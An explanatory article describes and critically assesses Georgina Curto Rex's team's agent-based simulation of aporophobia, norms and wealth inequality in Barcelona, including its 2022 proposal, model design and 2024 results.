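# Georgina Curto Rex's agent-based models of aporophobia, poverty and public policy

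## The question and the 2022 research proposal

Georgina Curto Rex, who publishes as Georgina Curto, is an AI researcher who uses computer simulations to study whether discrimination against the poor makes poverty harder to reduce. According to United Nations University's *Georgina Curto Rex*, she is a senior researcher and team lead at the university's institute in Macau and previously worked at the University of Notre Dame in the United States. Her main collaborators on the simulations are Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra, computer scientists at the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona (IIIA-CSIC). Flavio Comim, of Ramon Llull University and Cambridge, took part in the original proposal. Alba Aguilera, also at the Barcelona institute, joined later and is first author of the paper with the first simulation results.

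### Aporophobia

Aporophobia is the rejection of poor people because they are poor. Adela Cortina, a moral philosopher at the University of Valencia, coined the word from the Greek *áporos*, someone without resources. Aguilera, Montes and colleagues (2024) quote her definition in *Can Poverty Be Reduced by Acting on Discrimination?*: "rejection, aversion and fear directed toward the poor". The team's papers date the coinage to either 1995 or 2017, the year of Cortina's book on the subject. Cortina starts from the treatment of foreigners. She observes, in a passage quoted in Storm's *We are not really afraid of foreigners*, that people welcome rich foreigners, who may invest, and disdain those who seem to have nothing useful to offer. On this view, much of what is called xenophobia is a reaction to foreigners' lack of money.

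The word quickly entered Spanish public life. Fundéu, a foundation that advises on Spanish usage, chose it as word of the year (La Marea, 2021). Organic Law 8/2021 of 4 June added aporophobia to the Penal Code's list of aggravating motives, which also includes racism, antisemitism, sex, age and disability. Rodríguez Ramos (2022) explains that the law gave aporophobia a legal weight of its own in criminal cases.

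An aggravating motive raises the penalty for an act that is already a crime, such as assault, but it does not change rules that themselves burden the poor. *An Agent-Based Model for Poverty and Discrimination Policy-Making* (Montes, Curto and colleagues, 2023) cites a Spanish regulation that fines people between 100 and 600 euros for misusing public furniture, for instance by sleeping on a bench. The team uses the term "institutional aporophobia" for this kind of discrimination, which is part of the law rather than a matter of private feelings.

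### From merit to blame

The hypothesis comes from *A Norm Optimisation Approach to SDGs* (Curto, Montes and colleagues, 2022). (The SDGs are the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, the first of which is to end poverty.) It starts from the idea of equal opportunity, which politicians invoke when they tell the poor that they can prosper if they study and work hard. The political philosopher Michael Sandel, whose *The Tyranny of Merit* the paper draws on heavily, links this message to stigma because it implies that people who are still poor wasted their chance to rise.

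The promise is also a poor description of how people's lives go. About 7% of Americans who start in the poorest fifth reach the richest fifth, a figure the team takes from the economist Raj Chetty and colleagues. If starting position made no difference, 20% would. Germany does even worse, according to OECD data. The team also draws on the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin, who argues that perfect equality of opportunity is impossible because children grow up in different surroundings from birth.

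Blame then makes anti-poverty policy unpopular. The team draws on writing about the "undeserving poor", including David Everatt's study of the poorest parts of South Africa. Where voters think that poor people brought poverty on themselves, governments struggle to pass laws that help the poor, and officials have to sort the unlucky from the supposedly irresponsible. Stigma also harms poor people directly. Others avoid, discriminate against and sometimes attack them, and Curto and colleagues list resentment, insecurity and self-hate among the results, all of which make it harder to escape poverty. So a given amount of redistribution achieves less than it would in a society without this contempt. The proposal also includes a feedback loop, in which redistribution itself can breed resentment of the people it is meant to help.

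Some of these links have stronger evidence than others. The mobility figures are measurements, and there is an established literature on deservingness and support for welfare. The most important link, from aporophobia to more poverty, had no comparable evidence. Montes and colleagues acknowledged that they knew of no study that had "unequivocally shown that aporophobia hinders poverty reduction". Curto's own studies of bias against the poor in word embeddings (numerical representations of words that software learns from text) and on social media document the prejudice but not its effect on income.

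Two other parts of the argument look weaker than the proposal suggests. The proposal opens by declaring that traditional anti-poverty policies "have proved ineffective", with 700 million people still in extreme poverty. The later papers claim only that poverty reduction has slowed, which suggests that redistribution "could be losing" its effect. But poverty is still falling in that case, and the slowdown could have many causes. The proposal also cites work by Alberto Alesina and colleagues finding that Americans overestimate social mobility while Europeans underestimate it. If exaggerated faith in mobility feeds the blame, the mechanism ought to be weaker in Europe, yet the team chose Barcelona as its first case. New York, where the misperception fits the theory, was to come later, along with Johannesburg, according to the *Strategy* page of NOA-Poverty's website.

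### Trying out a law in software

An agent-based model is a simulation of many software individuals, called agents, each with its own attributes and a rule for choosing its next action. The agents share an environment. At each step they act, their actions change the environment, and they act again. The modeller measures the social outcome, such as the distribution of wealth, at the end of the run rather than programming it directly. To test a law, the modeller adds it to the environment, runs the model again and compares the outcomes.

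The method is useful when people's choices interfere with one another. Montes and colleagues give the example of a homeless person who goes to a community centre for shelter and finds no bed free. Whether that person sleeps indoors depends on what everyone else did that evening, which a calculation based on the average homeless person would leave out.

The case for simulating a law first is that evidence of its real effects normally comes only after it is in force, when any harm has already been done. Researchers had used agent-based models this way during the Covid-19 pandemic to compare measures such as lockdowns and mask mandates. Aguilera and colleagues also found earlier agent-based work on poverty, mostly about small communities, but none that approached poverty through discrimination.

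However, a simulation works out what follows from the behaviour its builders wrote into it. If that behaviour is wrong, more runs will not reveal the error.

### Choosing norms by their results

Montes and Sierra already had a method for choosing rules by simulation, which they introduced in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems* (2021) and developed in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022). They define a norm as a rule that an authority imposes, containing numbers the authority can adjust, such as a tax rate or a fine. A normative system is a set of norms with all the numbers filled in. The designer describes the states the society can be in, writes the norms and the permitted ranges for their numbers, and defines a function *f* for each value of interest that scores states from −1 (strongly against the value) to +1 (strongly for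 it). A search algorithm then looks for the numbers that produce the best score.

The grade of a normative system N with respect to a value v is its *alignment*:

Algn(N, v) = E[ *f*(final state of a run under N) ]

E is the expected value, which the computer estimates by averaging many runs because chance affects each one. Only the final state counts, so a society that falls into misery midway and recovers by the end scores as well as one that was comfortable throughout. Montes and Sierra mention that the designer could also grade the intermediate states.

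Their worked example is a toy tax system with 200 agents, whose starting wealth is random between 0 and 100. Ten of them always try to evade tax. The computer sorts the agents into five equal groups by wealth. Four norms, with twelve numbers to set in total, govern the agents: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the common fund (which grows by 5% before it is paid out), the probability of catching an evader, and the size of the fine. For the value *equality*, the grading function is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything). For *fairness*, it is 2p − 1, where p is the proportion of evaders who end up in the poorest group.

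The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from random settings, scores each one by simulation, blends the numbers of the better ones to make new candidates, carries over a few of the best unchanged, and repeats. In the toy system, it reached an alignment of 0.95 for equality (meaning a final Gini coefficient of about 0.025) and 0.93 for fairness.

Settings that scored well on one value could score badly on another. The best settings for equality scored −0.28 on fairness, and some evaders finished among the richest agents. The best settings for fairness scored a respectable 0.60 on equality, but partly by impoverishing honest taxpayers, and they returned only 2% of the common fund to the poorest fifth. The algorithm had optimised the function as it was written, so optimising for "minimum poverty" could also have harmful side effects.

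To see which norm did the work, Montes and Sierra borrowed the Shapley value from cooperative game theory, where it divides a coalition's winnings among its members. Here the norms are the members and alignment is the winnings. The computer switches the norms on in every possible combination, and a norm's Shapley value is the weighted average of the change in alignment when that norm joins. "Off" means resetting its numbers to a baseline under which, with all four norms off, nobody's wealth changes. Montes and Sierra obtained these values:

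| Norm | Credit for equality | Credit for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Shares of the common fund | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Chance of catching evaders | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| Size of the fine | 0.01 | 0.42 |

The credits in each column add up to the improvement over the baseline. Wealth distributed uniformly between 0 and 100 has a Gini coefficient of about a third, so equality starts at roughly 0.33. Adding the 0.61 in the first column gives about 0.94, which differs from the reported 0.95 because of rounding.

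Redistribution reduces inequality in this model, even though the shares of the fund have a Shapley value of only 0.03. The equality-optimal tax rates are fairly flat, between 20% and 35%, and a flat tax shrinks everybody's wealth in the same proportion, which leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. Paying the money back evenly closes the gap. So Montes and Sierra (2021) can't be right that inequality falls mostly when the taxes are collected, before the money is redistributed. The norm's value is so low because its baseline already gives each group an equal fifth, so switching it "off" leaves an egalitarian payout in place. Shapley values of this kind measure a norm against whatever the designer chose as its absence, and a policymaker who took the table at face value could cut the wrong programme.

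### The proposal

Curto and Montes, who contributed equally to the paper, proposed with their co-authors to apply these methods to poverty. They submitted the plan to the AI for Good track of the 2022 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), in a category that was new that year. IJCAI's *Call for Papers* specified that entries in this category were ideas meant to attract collaborators and lead to papers in 2023 or 2024, "not descriptions of ongoing projects". The plan won the track's project award in Vienna that July, before there was a model or any results. Curto had done the work as a doctoral student, according to the University of Notre Dame (2022) in *ND postdoc Georgina Curto Rex accepts the AI for Good Track Project Award*.

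The proposal's new element was aporophobia, which would have two roles in the simulation. It would be a social indicator that the norms should reduce, alongside poverty. It would also affect individual behavior. The preliminary idea was that an agent's aporophobia would limit the range of norm settings it accepts, and so its willingness to comply. Suppose, for illustration, that a norm fixes the share of tax revenue that goes to the poorest fifth. A tolerant agent might accept anything up to 40%, while a hostile one stops cooperating above 10%. A generous setting would then work in a tolerant population but fail in a hostile one. By varying the level of hostility, the team could look for the threshold below which anti-poverty policy succeeds.

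This was a considerable extension, because in the toy tax system evaders always evade and everyone else always pays, so the agents have no attitudes. Work outside Barcelona had the same gap. Riad, Carvalho and Golpayegani (2023), who were working on a similar search for norms, complained that existing methods dealt with one value at a time and ignored differences between agents.

The proposal also risked circularity. If the modeller programs hostile agents to refuse to cooperate with redistribution, hostility will undermine redistribution in the simulation. The interesting result would be the size of the effect, which depends on how hostile real people are and what they refuse to do. The model therefore relied heavily on a survey of aporophobia that the team planned to design and run, since psychologists had produced little on the subject. Curto and colleagues wanted respondents from many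 countries and backgrounds, and recognised that people are seldom candid about their prejudices. They also planned to use surveys at the end of the project to find out whether people would accept the norms selected through the simulation and whether reading about them changed anyone's attitude.

The rest of the plan followed Montes and Sierra. The team would probably use a genetic algorithm to search for the levels of equal opportunity and social solidarity that best served two values, "minimum poverty" and "maximum fairness". Fairness now meant the absence of discrimination against the poor and no longer concerned tax evaders. Shapley values would measure how much each norm contributed. The team still had to write the functions that would define the two values, which the proposal lists as one of its challenges. The team wanted a measure of poverty broader than income, following the economist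 Amartya Sen, for whom being poor means lacking the basic capabilities for a life with dignity.

The team allowed one calendar year for all this. It promised papers, open code, policy guidelines, an "aporophobia-meter" and, if money and time allowed, an interactive version of the simulation. The meter would track discrimination against the poor over time so that policymakers could compare it with poverty levels; NOA-Poverty's *A Norm Optimisation Approach to tackle poverty* also mentions economic indicators and historical events.

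The design had changed by December 2022, when the team presented its model's architecture at a workshop in Saarbrücken. Montes and colleagues left out individual attitudes, saying there was no established psychological research to base them on. The model would represent aporophobia only through the laws in force, which charities working with poor people would help label as more or less discriminatory. The team moved the search for optimal norms to a third stage, after building the model and testing whether aporophobia affects poverty.

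## How the Barcelona model works

Aguilera and colleagues turned the 2022 design into a working program, the Aporophobia Agent-Based Model (AABM), which they published in 2024. Each step represents an hour, in which the agents' needs become a little more pressing, the agents act on them, and the program checks whether any law applies to their actions or their condition.

### The agents and their city

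Each agent has an age, gender, status, wealth, income, rent, district and home. The data come mainly from Barcelona's open-data service and cover four of the city's ten districts: Gràcia, Les Corts, Eixample and Sarrià-Sant Gervasi (the richest of the ten). Municipal data miss people without an address or valid papers, so the team added figures from organisations that work with homeless people. The program converts the combined data into probability distributions and draws each agent's attributes from them.

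In *Agent-based Modeling for Policy-Making in Inequity Contexts*, Aguilera later described these profiles as sampled from "macro data", meaning statistics about whole populations rather than records of individuals. Such statistics do not show which rents go with which incomes. The team put a properly validated synthetic population first on its list of improvements.

An agent's most important attribute is its status, which determines what actions it can take. An agent is employed, unemployed, retired or homeless. Only employed agents can go to work, and only homeless agents can go to a reception centre, which offers shelter, food and other help. In the 2022 design, a homeless agent was one without an address. Because the Barcelona model treats homelessness as a separate status, homeless agents cannot have jobs, though some homeless people do.

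The city is a 10-by-10 grid on which the program randomly places workplaces, schools, hospitals, leisure spots and other facilities. The layout does not resemble the map of Barcelona, and the team planned to replace it with real street data. Places can fill up, and some actions cost money. An agent whose wealth is below the price of food cannot go grocery shopping, even if it is hungry.

Agents choose freely only from 5 pm. Before then, employed agents have to work, and at night all agents have to sleep.

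### Needs and choices

The decision rule comes from ASSOCC, a simulation of the Covid-19 pandemic that Dignum, Davidsson and colleagues (2020) presented in *Analysing the combined health, social and economic impacts of the corovanvirus pandemic*. They argued that epidemiological models represent people as passive carriers of a virus and so overlook how they respond to restrictions. ASSOCC's agents have needs, such as safety, belonging and autonomy. These needs become less satisfied over time, and the agents act to satisfy them again. In one scenario, closing schools and having parents work from home did not lower the peak of infections, because the agents lacked company during the week and went to the shops at the weekend, where they mixed with strangers.

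Kammler, Onnes and colleagues (2020), in *Social Simulations for Intelligently Beating COVID-19*, compare the needs to water tanks. An agent does not spend all its time on its highest-ranked need, because a less important need whose tank is nearly empty can take precedence over an important one whose tank is still half full.

The AABM includes fourteen needs in four categories taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy. The physiological needs are food, shelter, sleep and health. Safety covers clothing, financial security, employment and education; belonging covers family, friendship and intimacy; and esteem covers freedom, status and self-esteem. The team left out self-actualisation, the top of the hierarchy, on the grounds that unmet basic needs usually keep people from reaching it.

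Each need *n* has a satisfaction level, NSL, between 0 and 1. The starting levels are random, with an average that depends on the agent's status. From then on each need decays:

NSL(*n*) now = γ × NSL(*n*) one step earlier

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a need's satisfaction that remains after each hour. The team calls it the decay rate, but a higher γ means slower decay. If γ were 0.95, satisfaction would fall from 1 to about 0.60 in ten hours. The value of γ depends on the need and on the agent's status, so satisfaction can fall faster for food than for friendship, and faster for a homeless agent than for an employed one.

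The urgency of a need is whatever is missing:

Urg(*n*) = 1 − NSL(*n*)

To choose an action, the agent looks up how much each available action should satisfy each need. These expected satisfactions, Sat(*n*, *a*), also run from 0 to 1 and sit in a table called the satisfaction matrix, with a separate matrix for each status. The agent multiplies each expected satisfaction by the urgency of the need, adds up the products within each category, multiplies each category's sum by the importance of that category, Imp(*c*), and adds the results:

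Score(*a*) = Σ over categories *c* of [ Imp(*c*) × Σ over needs *n* in *c* of Sat(*n*, *a*) × Urg(*n*) ]

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Kammler and colleagues outline ASSOCC's rule as a plain weighted sum of satisfactions, whereas urgency is a separate factor in the AABM.

After the action, the program raises the agent's satisfaction levels:

NSL(*n*) after = NSL(*n*) before + α × Sat(*n*, *a*)

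The team set α to 0.5 in every simulation, so an action that suits a need perfectly raises that need's satisfaction by half of the full scale. An agent with an empty stomach therefore has to eat twice to be full.

### One hungry agent

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025) reused the model in *What Would an LLM Do?*, a study of policy advice from language models. Their appendix contains a satisfaction matrix for homeless agents, with fourteen rows of needs and eleven columns of actions. Their rule for refilling needs, unlike the one above, raises only the most pressing need (by 0.7 times the matrix value), but the matrix works equally well with the 2024 score.

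This example uses invented urgencies for a homeless agent: 0.8 for food, 0.6 for shelter, 0.3 for sleep and 0.2 for health. It counts only the physiological needs, with an importance of 1.

| Action | Food | Shelter | Sleep | Health | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the grocery | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.86 |
| Go to the reception centre | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Steal food | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
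| Go out for leisure | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.32 |
| Sleep on the street | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Go to hospital | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| Beg | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |

The other four actions (shopping for clothes, stealing clothes, investing in education and going to prison) score zero here. Going to the grocery scores highest, at 1.0 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.86. An agent without money can't shop there, so it goes to the reception centre, which scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.82. With α at 0.5, the visit raises its food level from 0.20 to 0.45 and its shelter level from 0.40 to 0.75. If the centre is closed to it, the agent steals food and can be fined, or imprisoned if it has no money at all.

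This sequence is sensible, but it depends on leaving out the other ten needs. Suppose those are all half satisfied and every category has an importance of 1. Investing in education now scores 1.50, because it helps with five needs at once, while the reception centre scores 0.97 and the grocery still scores 0.86. The starving agent therefore signs up for a course, and if it can't pay for the course or for an evening out, it begs (1.12) rather than going to the centre for a meal. Maslow's ordering has to come from the importance weights rather than the formula itself, and the weights for the higher categories must be low enough to keep food and shelter first.

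Aguilera and colleagues tuned these weights, the decay rates and the matrices in trial runs for each status. They tracked wealth, need levels and how often agents took each action, and adjusted the numbers until the behaviour seemed typical. This is a reasonable way to get a prototype running, but it relies on the researchers' idea of how homeless people behave.

Some entries in the matrix are hard to defend. Begging contributes 0.6 to an agent's status, as much as investing in education, which is a strange assumption for a project about contempt for the poor. Stealing clothes raises self-esteem as much as buying them. Nothing a homeless agent can do satisfies its need for family. The reception centre provides shelter but doesn't satisfy the need for sleep, and only sleeping on the street does. If the 2024 matrix had the same entries, a homeless agent could not choose to rest without doing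 something the model's laws punish.

### From statute to code

In the 2022 workshop paper, Montes and colleagues planned to break laws down with the Institutional Grammar, a scheme that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995 for describing rules in a uniform way. It divides a rule into five fields: whom it applies to, whether it obliges, permits or forbids, which action it concerns, under what conditions, and what happens to violators. Spain's minimum vital income, a benefit for people with little or no income, comes out like this:

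- **Attribute** (who): residents of Spain who have an address and a bank account
- **Deontic**: permission
- **Aim**: claim the benefit
- **Condition**: none
- **Or else**: none

The team also meant to record which law each rule belonged to, which level of government had issued it, and how discriminatory or redistributive it was.

By 2024 the format was simpler. A norm consists of an identifier, a label, a condition that the program checks for each agent, and an effect that it applies when the condition holds. Aguilera and colleagues coded six:

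| Norm | Condition | Effect | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unemployment benefit | Unemployed, after a month | Wealth rises by €700 | Non-aporophobic |
| 2. Minimum vital income | Wealth zero or less, after a month | Wealth rises by €735 | Non-aporophobic |
| 3. Housing | Homeless, after a month | Receives a home; status becomes unemployed | Non-aporophobic |
| 4. Fine | Sleeps on the street or steals food; wealth zero or more | Wealth falls by €500 | Aporophobic |
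| 5. Prison in place of a fine | Sleeps on the street or steals food; wealth zero or less | Goes to prison; debt rises by €500 | Aporophobic |
| 6. Eviction | Wealth zero or less, after a month | Loses home | Aporophobic |

One norm can trigger another. An agent with €100 that steals food pays the fine and ends up at −€400, so the next theft sends it to prison. If it has a home, it is also on course for eviction. The norms can also combine to help an agent. Norm 3 turns a homeless agent into an unemployed one, which can then draw the benefit under norm 1.

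The coded norms omit much of the law they represent. Norm 1 is described as a benefit for people who have paid enough contributions, but the published condition is simplified and requires only that the agent be unemployed. Norm 2 omits the requirements to have an address, residency and a bank account, and to apply, so any agent that runs out of money receives €735.

Norm 3 departs even further from its cited source, the regulation on emergency housing in Barcelona. According to the slides that Montes and colleagues showed at the 2022 workshop, this scheme is for people who have lost their usual home and does not apply to those who are already homeless, but the norm gives every homeless agent a home after a month. It looks more like a regional proposal, also on the slides, to make decent housing a guaranteed right, and Aguilera and colleagues say that some of their policies were still under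 parliamentary discussion.

These changes affect what "institutional aporophobia" means in the model. The slides listed the address requirement and the exclusion of homeless people from emergency housing among the rules to be studied. Both rules keep anti-poverty law from helping the people who need it most. The AABM has no such rules, because everyone who meets a simple test of need receives its benefits, and its aporophobic norms are all penalties or evictions.

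### Who decided which laws are aporophobic

The labels came from work with organisations that specialise in poverty and homelessness. The team names one of them, Arrels Fundació, and in both papers thanks the head of its legal team, Beatriz Fernández, for helping to identify the relevant laws. Arrels has supported and housed people living on Barcelona's streets since 1987, according to its submission to the United Nations on laws that penalise homelessness (Arrels Fundació, 2023).

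Arrels Fundació knows these laws from practice and also campaigns against some of them. Its *In each municipality* calls on towns to exempt people living on the street from the prohibitions and penalties in their public-order bylaws, since someone without a home cannot comply with them. Norm 4 is based on one such bylaw, the ordinance on civic behaviour that Barcelona adopted in 2005 and has since replaced. When the city set about reforming it, Arrels's *Aportacions en relació a la reforma de l'Ordenança de Mesures* (2025) asked the city to name aporophobia explicitly alongside racism, sexism and homophobia. The new ordinance, which took effect in February 2026 (Ara, *The key points of Barcelona's new coexistence ordinance*, 2026), recognises aporophobia as a form of discrimination, according to Diari Catalunya's *Barcelona's New Civility Ordinance Takes Effect February 15 with Higher Fines*.

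This kind of expert judgement is a sensible basis for the labels, and the team had no obvious alternative. Still, a city official might call the fine a public-order measure and the eviction rule a protection for landlords. The 2022 plan to grade each law by degree would have left some room for such disagreements, but the AABM has only the two labels.

### What the model assumes away

Aguilera and colleagues assume that all agents know the laws and obey them, that enforcement is flawless, and that nothing the agents do can change the law. The model has no police, social workers, courts or elections. The team wanted to isolate the effects of the policies from the process of making and administering them.

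"Obey" is best read as meaning that the consequences always follow, so every eligible agent receives its benefit and every offender is penalized. It can't mean that agents never break a rule, because norms 4 and 5 would then never apply. In real life, some people don't claim money they are entitled to, and police officers sometimes ignore people sleeping in doorways.

Fines in the AABM cannot deter even agents who know the law, because the score that decides an agent's next action includes satisfaction, urgency and importance but no term for penalties. A hungry agent about to steal food does not take into account the €500 it will lose, although the fine does make it poorer. ASSOCC's agents had a need to comply with rules, which became less satisfied when they broke lockdown, and this held some of them back. The AABM's fourteen needs do not include one for compliance.

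The workshop paper proposed measuring poverty by how well agents could meet needs such as housing, food and education. In the 2024 model, needs only guide agents' behaviour, and the measured outcome is the distribution of wealth. A lack of warmth, sleep or friends therefore affects the result only if it also costs the agent money.

The model's largest omission is aporophobia as Cortina defines it. No agent in the AABM dislikes, fears or avoids the poor. There are no employers who reject applicants from a shelter or landlords who turn away tenants on benefits. An agent's esteem depends on its own actions and the passage of time, not on what other agents think of it. Agents also don't vote, so the model doesn't represent the 2022 argument that blaming the poor makes anti-poverty laws unpopular. Individual attitudes are missing for lack of psychological research, and the workshop slides describe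 the model's aporophobia as "not individual yet".

In the AABM, aporophobia appears only as a label on norms, which the team uses to sort the results. Deleting all six labels would not change how any agent behaves or how much money it ends up with. IIIA-CSIC's methodology page still describes a model in which norms increase or reduce the level of aporophobia, which in turn affects poverty, but the AABM has no such level.

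## What the Barcelona simulations found and what they can show

The labels don't affect how the agents behave, so the 2024 experiment amounts to switching six rules on and off and checking how much money each agent has at the end. There are 2⁶ = 64 combinations, including the one with no rules. Aguilera and colleagues ran each combination ten times because the agents' starting wealth and other attributes are partly random. Each run had 100 agents and lasted 2,880 one-hour steps, or four months. The team pooled the final wealths from each combination's ten runs into one distribution of 1,000 values and compared it with the distribution from the runs without rules.

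### The Gini coefficient

The team used the Gini coefficient to measure how unequal each distribution was. The coefficient is the sum of the differences in wealth between every pair of agents, divided by the number of agents times their total wealth. If four agents have €0, €100, €200 and €300, the six differences add up to €1,000, and 4 × €600 is €2,400, so the coefficient is 0.42. If the agent with €100 loses it all to the richest one, the differences add up to €1,400 and the coefficient rises to 0.58. The coefficients for the 64 combinations cover a similar range, from 0.405 to 0.600.

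The coefficient is guaranteed to stay between 0 and 1 only if nobody is in debt. If the poorest of the original four agents owed €400 instead of having nothing, the coefficient would be 2.75. Fines push agents in the AABM into debt, and Aguilera and colleagues don't explain how their calculation treats negative wealth.

### Results

The norms had the effects the team expected when applied in groups. The three non-aporophobic norms together lowered the Gini coefficient by 18.8%, to 0.405, the lowest value of all, and the three aporophobic norms together raised it by 20.8%. These figures imply a coefficient of about 0.50 with no norms in force.

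The team also reports how many agents ended up in the lowest wealth group and what status they had:

| Norms in force | Change in Gini | Agents in lowest group | Their status |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 23.8% | 71% unemployed, 28% homeless |
| 1. Unemployment benefit | Lower | 7.9% | All homeless |
| 2. Minimum vital income | About +3.5% | 26.6% | 69% unemployed, 32% homeless |
| 3. Housing | About +3.5% | 27.0% | 99% unemployed, 1% employed |
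| 4. Fine | About +3.5% | Not given | Not given |
| 5. Prison in place of a fine | +18.3% | 37% | Homeless |
| 6. Eviction | +4.7% | Not given | Not given |
| 1, 2 and 3 | −18.8% | 7.0% | 93% unemployed, 6% employed |
| 4, 5 and 6 | +20.8% | 39.3% | Homeless |

The team calls the lowest group the "bankruptcy bar", meaning the leftmost bar of the wealth histogram rather than everyone below a stated poverty line.

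The norms matched their labels much less closely when tested one at a time. Only unemployment benefit lowered the Gini coefficient compared with having no norm. Minimum income and housing, the other two norms labelled helpful, raised it slightly, by about as much as fining people for sleeping on the street did.

Some of these small changes may be due to chance. The team gives standard deviations of about 0.02 for the highest and lowest coefficients. If the other combinations vary as much from run to run, two ten-run averages would typically differ by a little under 0.01 by chance. An increase of 3.5% is about 0.018, roughly twice that. The evidence that minimum income, housing or the fine changed inequality is therefore weak. The effects of the prison norm and of the two groups are much too large to be due to chance.

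### Three odd results

Even finding that minimum income had no effect would be strange. Minimum income (norm 2) pays €735 to agents with no money, while unemployment benefit (norm 1) pays €700 to unemployed agents. Most agents in the lowest group are unemployed, so the two payments should help many of the same agents. But unemployment benefit removed every unemployed agent from that group, and minimum income left about as many there as before.

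Aguilera and colleagues say that minimum income affects all agents equally and so leaves the overall distribution much the same. This contradicts their table of norms, in which only agents with no money qualify. Even an equal payment to everybody would lower the Gini coefficient, because the gaps between agents would stay the same while total wealth grew. If each of the four agents above received €100, the coefficient would fall from 0.42 to 0.25. Timing may partly explain the result, since norm 2 helps only agents that have already run out of money, but a mistake in the program could produce the same pattern.

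The same passage swaps the numbers of the two norms, calling housing "norm 2" and minimum income "norm 3". The next paragraph returns to the table's numbering, which must be the right one for the status figures, because no homeless agents remain in the lowest group under norm 3, as expected if norm 3 is the law that houses them. The swap doesn't affect the comparison of Gini coefficients, because the two norms had nearly the same effect.

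Norm 5, the prison norm, has the largest effect of any single norm, but the model probably makes it too harsh. As published, it sends the agent to prison and adds €500 to its debt, whereas a person whose fine is commuted to imprisonment serves time instead of paying. It can also apply repeatedly to an agent that is already broke, while norm 4 on its own stops fining agents once their wealth falls below zero. If debts count as negative wealth, an agent could end up thousands of euros in debt within a few weeks.

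The homelessness figures for this norm are also hard to explain. Homeless agents in the lowest group made up about 7% of the population with no norms in force and 37% with the prison norm, although this norm takes away nobody's home. If homeless agents were only a small portion of the population, as the paper says elsewhere, there can't have been that many from the start. Perhaps the program reclassifies prisoners as homeless.

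### Which norms did the work

The paper's broadest result is that inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, generally rises with the proportion of aporophobic norms when all the combinations are plotted. Aguilera and colleagues treat this as evidence that aporophobia and inequality go together.

Unemployment benefit and prison could produce that slope by themselves. Of the seven combinations that contain only non-aporophobic norms, four include unemployment benefit and none includes prison. Of the seven that contain only aporophobic norms, four include prison and none includes unemployment benefit. The average coefficient would therefore rise from one end of the plot to the other even if the remaining four norms had no effect. The group results also suggest this, since prison alone raised the coefficient by 18.3% and the fine and eviction added only another 2.5 percentage points.

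The combination with the highest coefficient, 0.600, is the clearest sign that the labels predict the outcomes poorly. It contains every norm except unemployment benefit, so only 60% of its norms are aporophobic. Adding minimum income and housing to the three aporophobic norms brought no visible improvement. Aguilera and colleagues point out that most of the low and intermediate coefficients come from combinations that include unemployment benefit.

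The 2022 proposal included a plan to use Shapley values to measure how much each norm contributed. With six norms, that calculation needs exactly the 64 results the team produced, but the 2024 paper sorts them by label instead.

### Discrimination and redistribution

A larger problem is that the labels coincide with whether a norm gives or takes. The three non-aporophobic norms all give agents money or a home, while the three aporophobic norms all take away money, liberty or a home. The groups could be renamed "giving" and "taking" without changing any number in the paper, and most people would believe without a simulation that giving to the poor makes wealth more equal than taking from them does.

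The hypothesis is that contempt for the poor makes a given amount of redistribution less effective. To test it, the team would have to keep redistribution fixed and vary discrimination. It might compare two minimum-income schemes with the same budget, one that pays everyone without money and one that also requires them to have an address and a bank account. As another control, it could use a norm that takes money without singling out the poor, such as a tax on the wealthy. If inequality still varied with the norms' labels in these cases, the result would be some evidence about the effect of discrimination.

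The amount of redistribution isn't fixed in the AABM either. As published, the benefit norms add money to an agent's wealth, but no other agent pays a tax to fund them and no public budget shrinks, because the team deliberately left government bodies out of the model. This also leaves out the taxpayers whose resentment was supposed to be part of the problem. Fines are deducted from agents' wealth without going to a treasury. The non-aporophobic combinations therefore add money to the city and the aporophobic ones remove some, so comparing them can't show which set of laws makes better use of a given budget.

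### Inequality and poverty

Inequality can fall without anyone becoming less poor. If the richest of the four agents lost €100 and nobody received it, the Gini coefficient would fall from 0.42 to 0.35. The coefficient would not change if everyone lost half their money.

Aguilera and colleagues acknowledge that inequality is not the same as poverty. They justify the measure with economic research which finds that inequality affects how much growth reduces poverty. That is a reason to care about inequality over the long run, but the AABM has no economic growth, and four months would be too short to see much of this effect. It is also too short to show most of what the team wants to know, such as whether a prison record keeps somebody out of work or whether a course leads to a job. The team has since moved to other outcome measures.

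The number of homeless agents would have been a more natural outcome for a study of laws on homelessness, because two laws can have similar effects on the coefficient but different effects on homelessness. Minimum income and housing changed the coefficient by about the same amount and left about the same share of agents at the bottom in status, but almost a third of those agents were homeless with minimum income and none were with housing.

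### The team's claims and the case for the model

The paper's abstract describes the simulation as a first step towards anti-poverty policies that tackle discrimination. According to its introduction, the paper aims to supply the missing empirical evidence that aporophobia hinders poverty reduction.

The conclusion is more careful, describing the model as a proof of concept and claiming evidence of a correlation between norms labelled aporophobic and wealth inequality. Montes and colleagues had promised evidence of a causal relationship between aporophobia and poverty in their earlier workshop paper. Aguilera and colleagues want a more realistic population, a wider range of policies (on education, for example) and outputs that would mean more to charities and officials, such as evictions and levels of homelessness.

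"Correlation" is an odd word for a simulation result, because the researchers switched the norms on and off themselves. Within the AABM, the prison norm causes the higher inequality. Whether Barcelona works like the AABM is uncertain, and the paper does not compare the simulated distribution of wealth, with or without the norms, with the city's real one. The result also depends partly on the team's beliefs, as Aguilera and colleagues tuned the agents until their behaviour looked typical and then observed that the results "fit our expectations". Real demographic data make the agents' ages and rents more plausible but don't test whether the norms affect inequality in Barcelona as they do in the model, so the simulation doesn't provide the missing empirical evidence.

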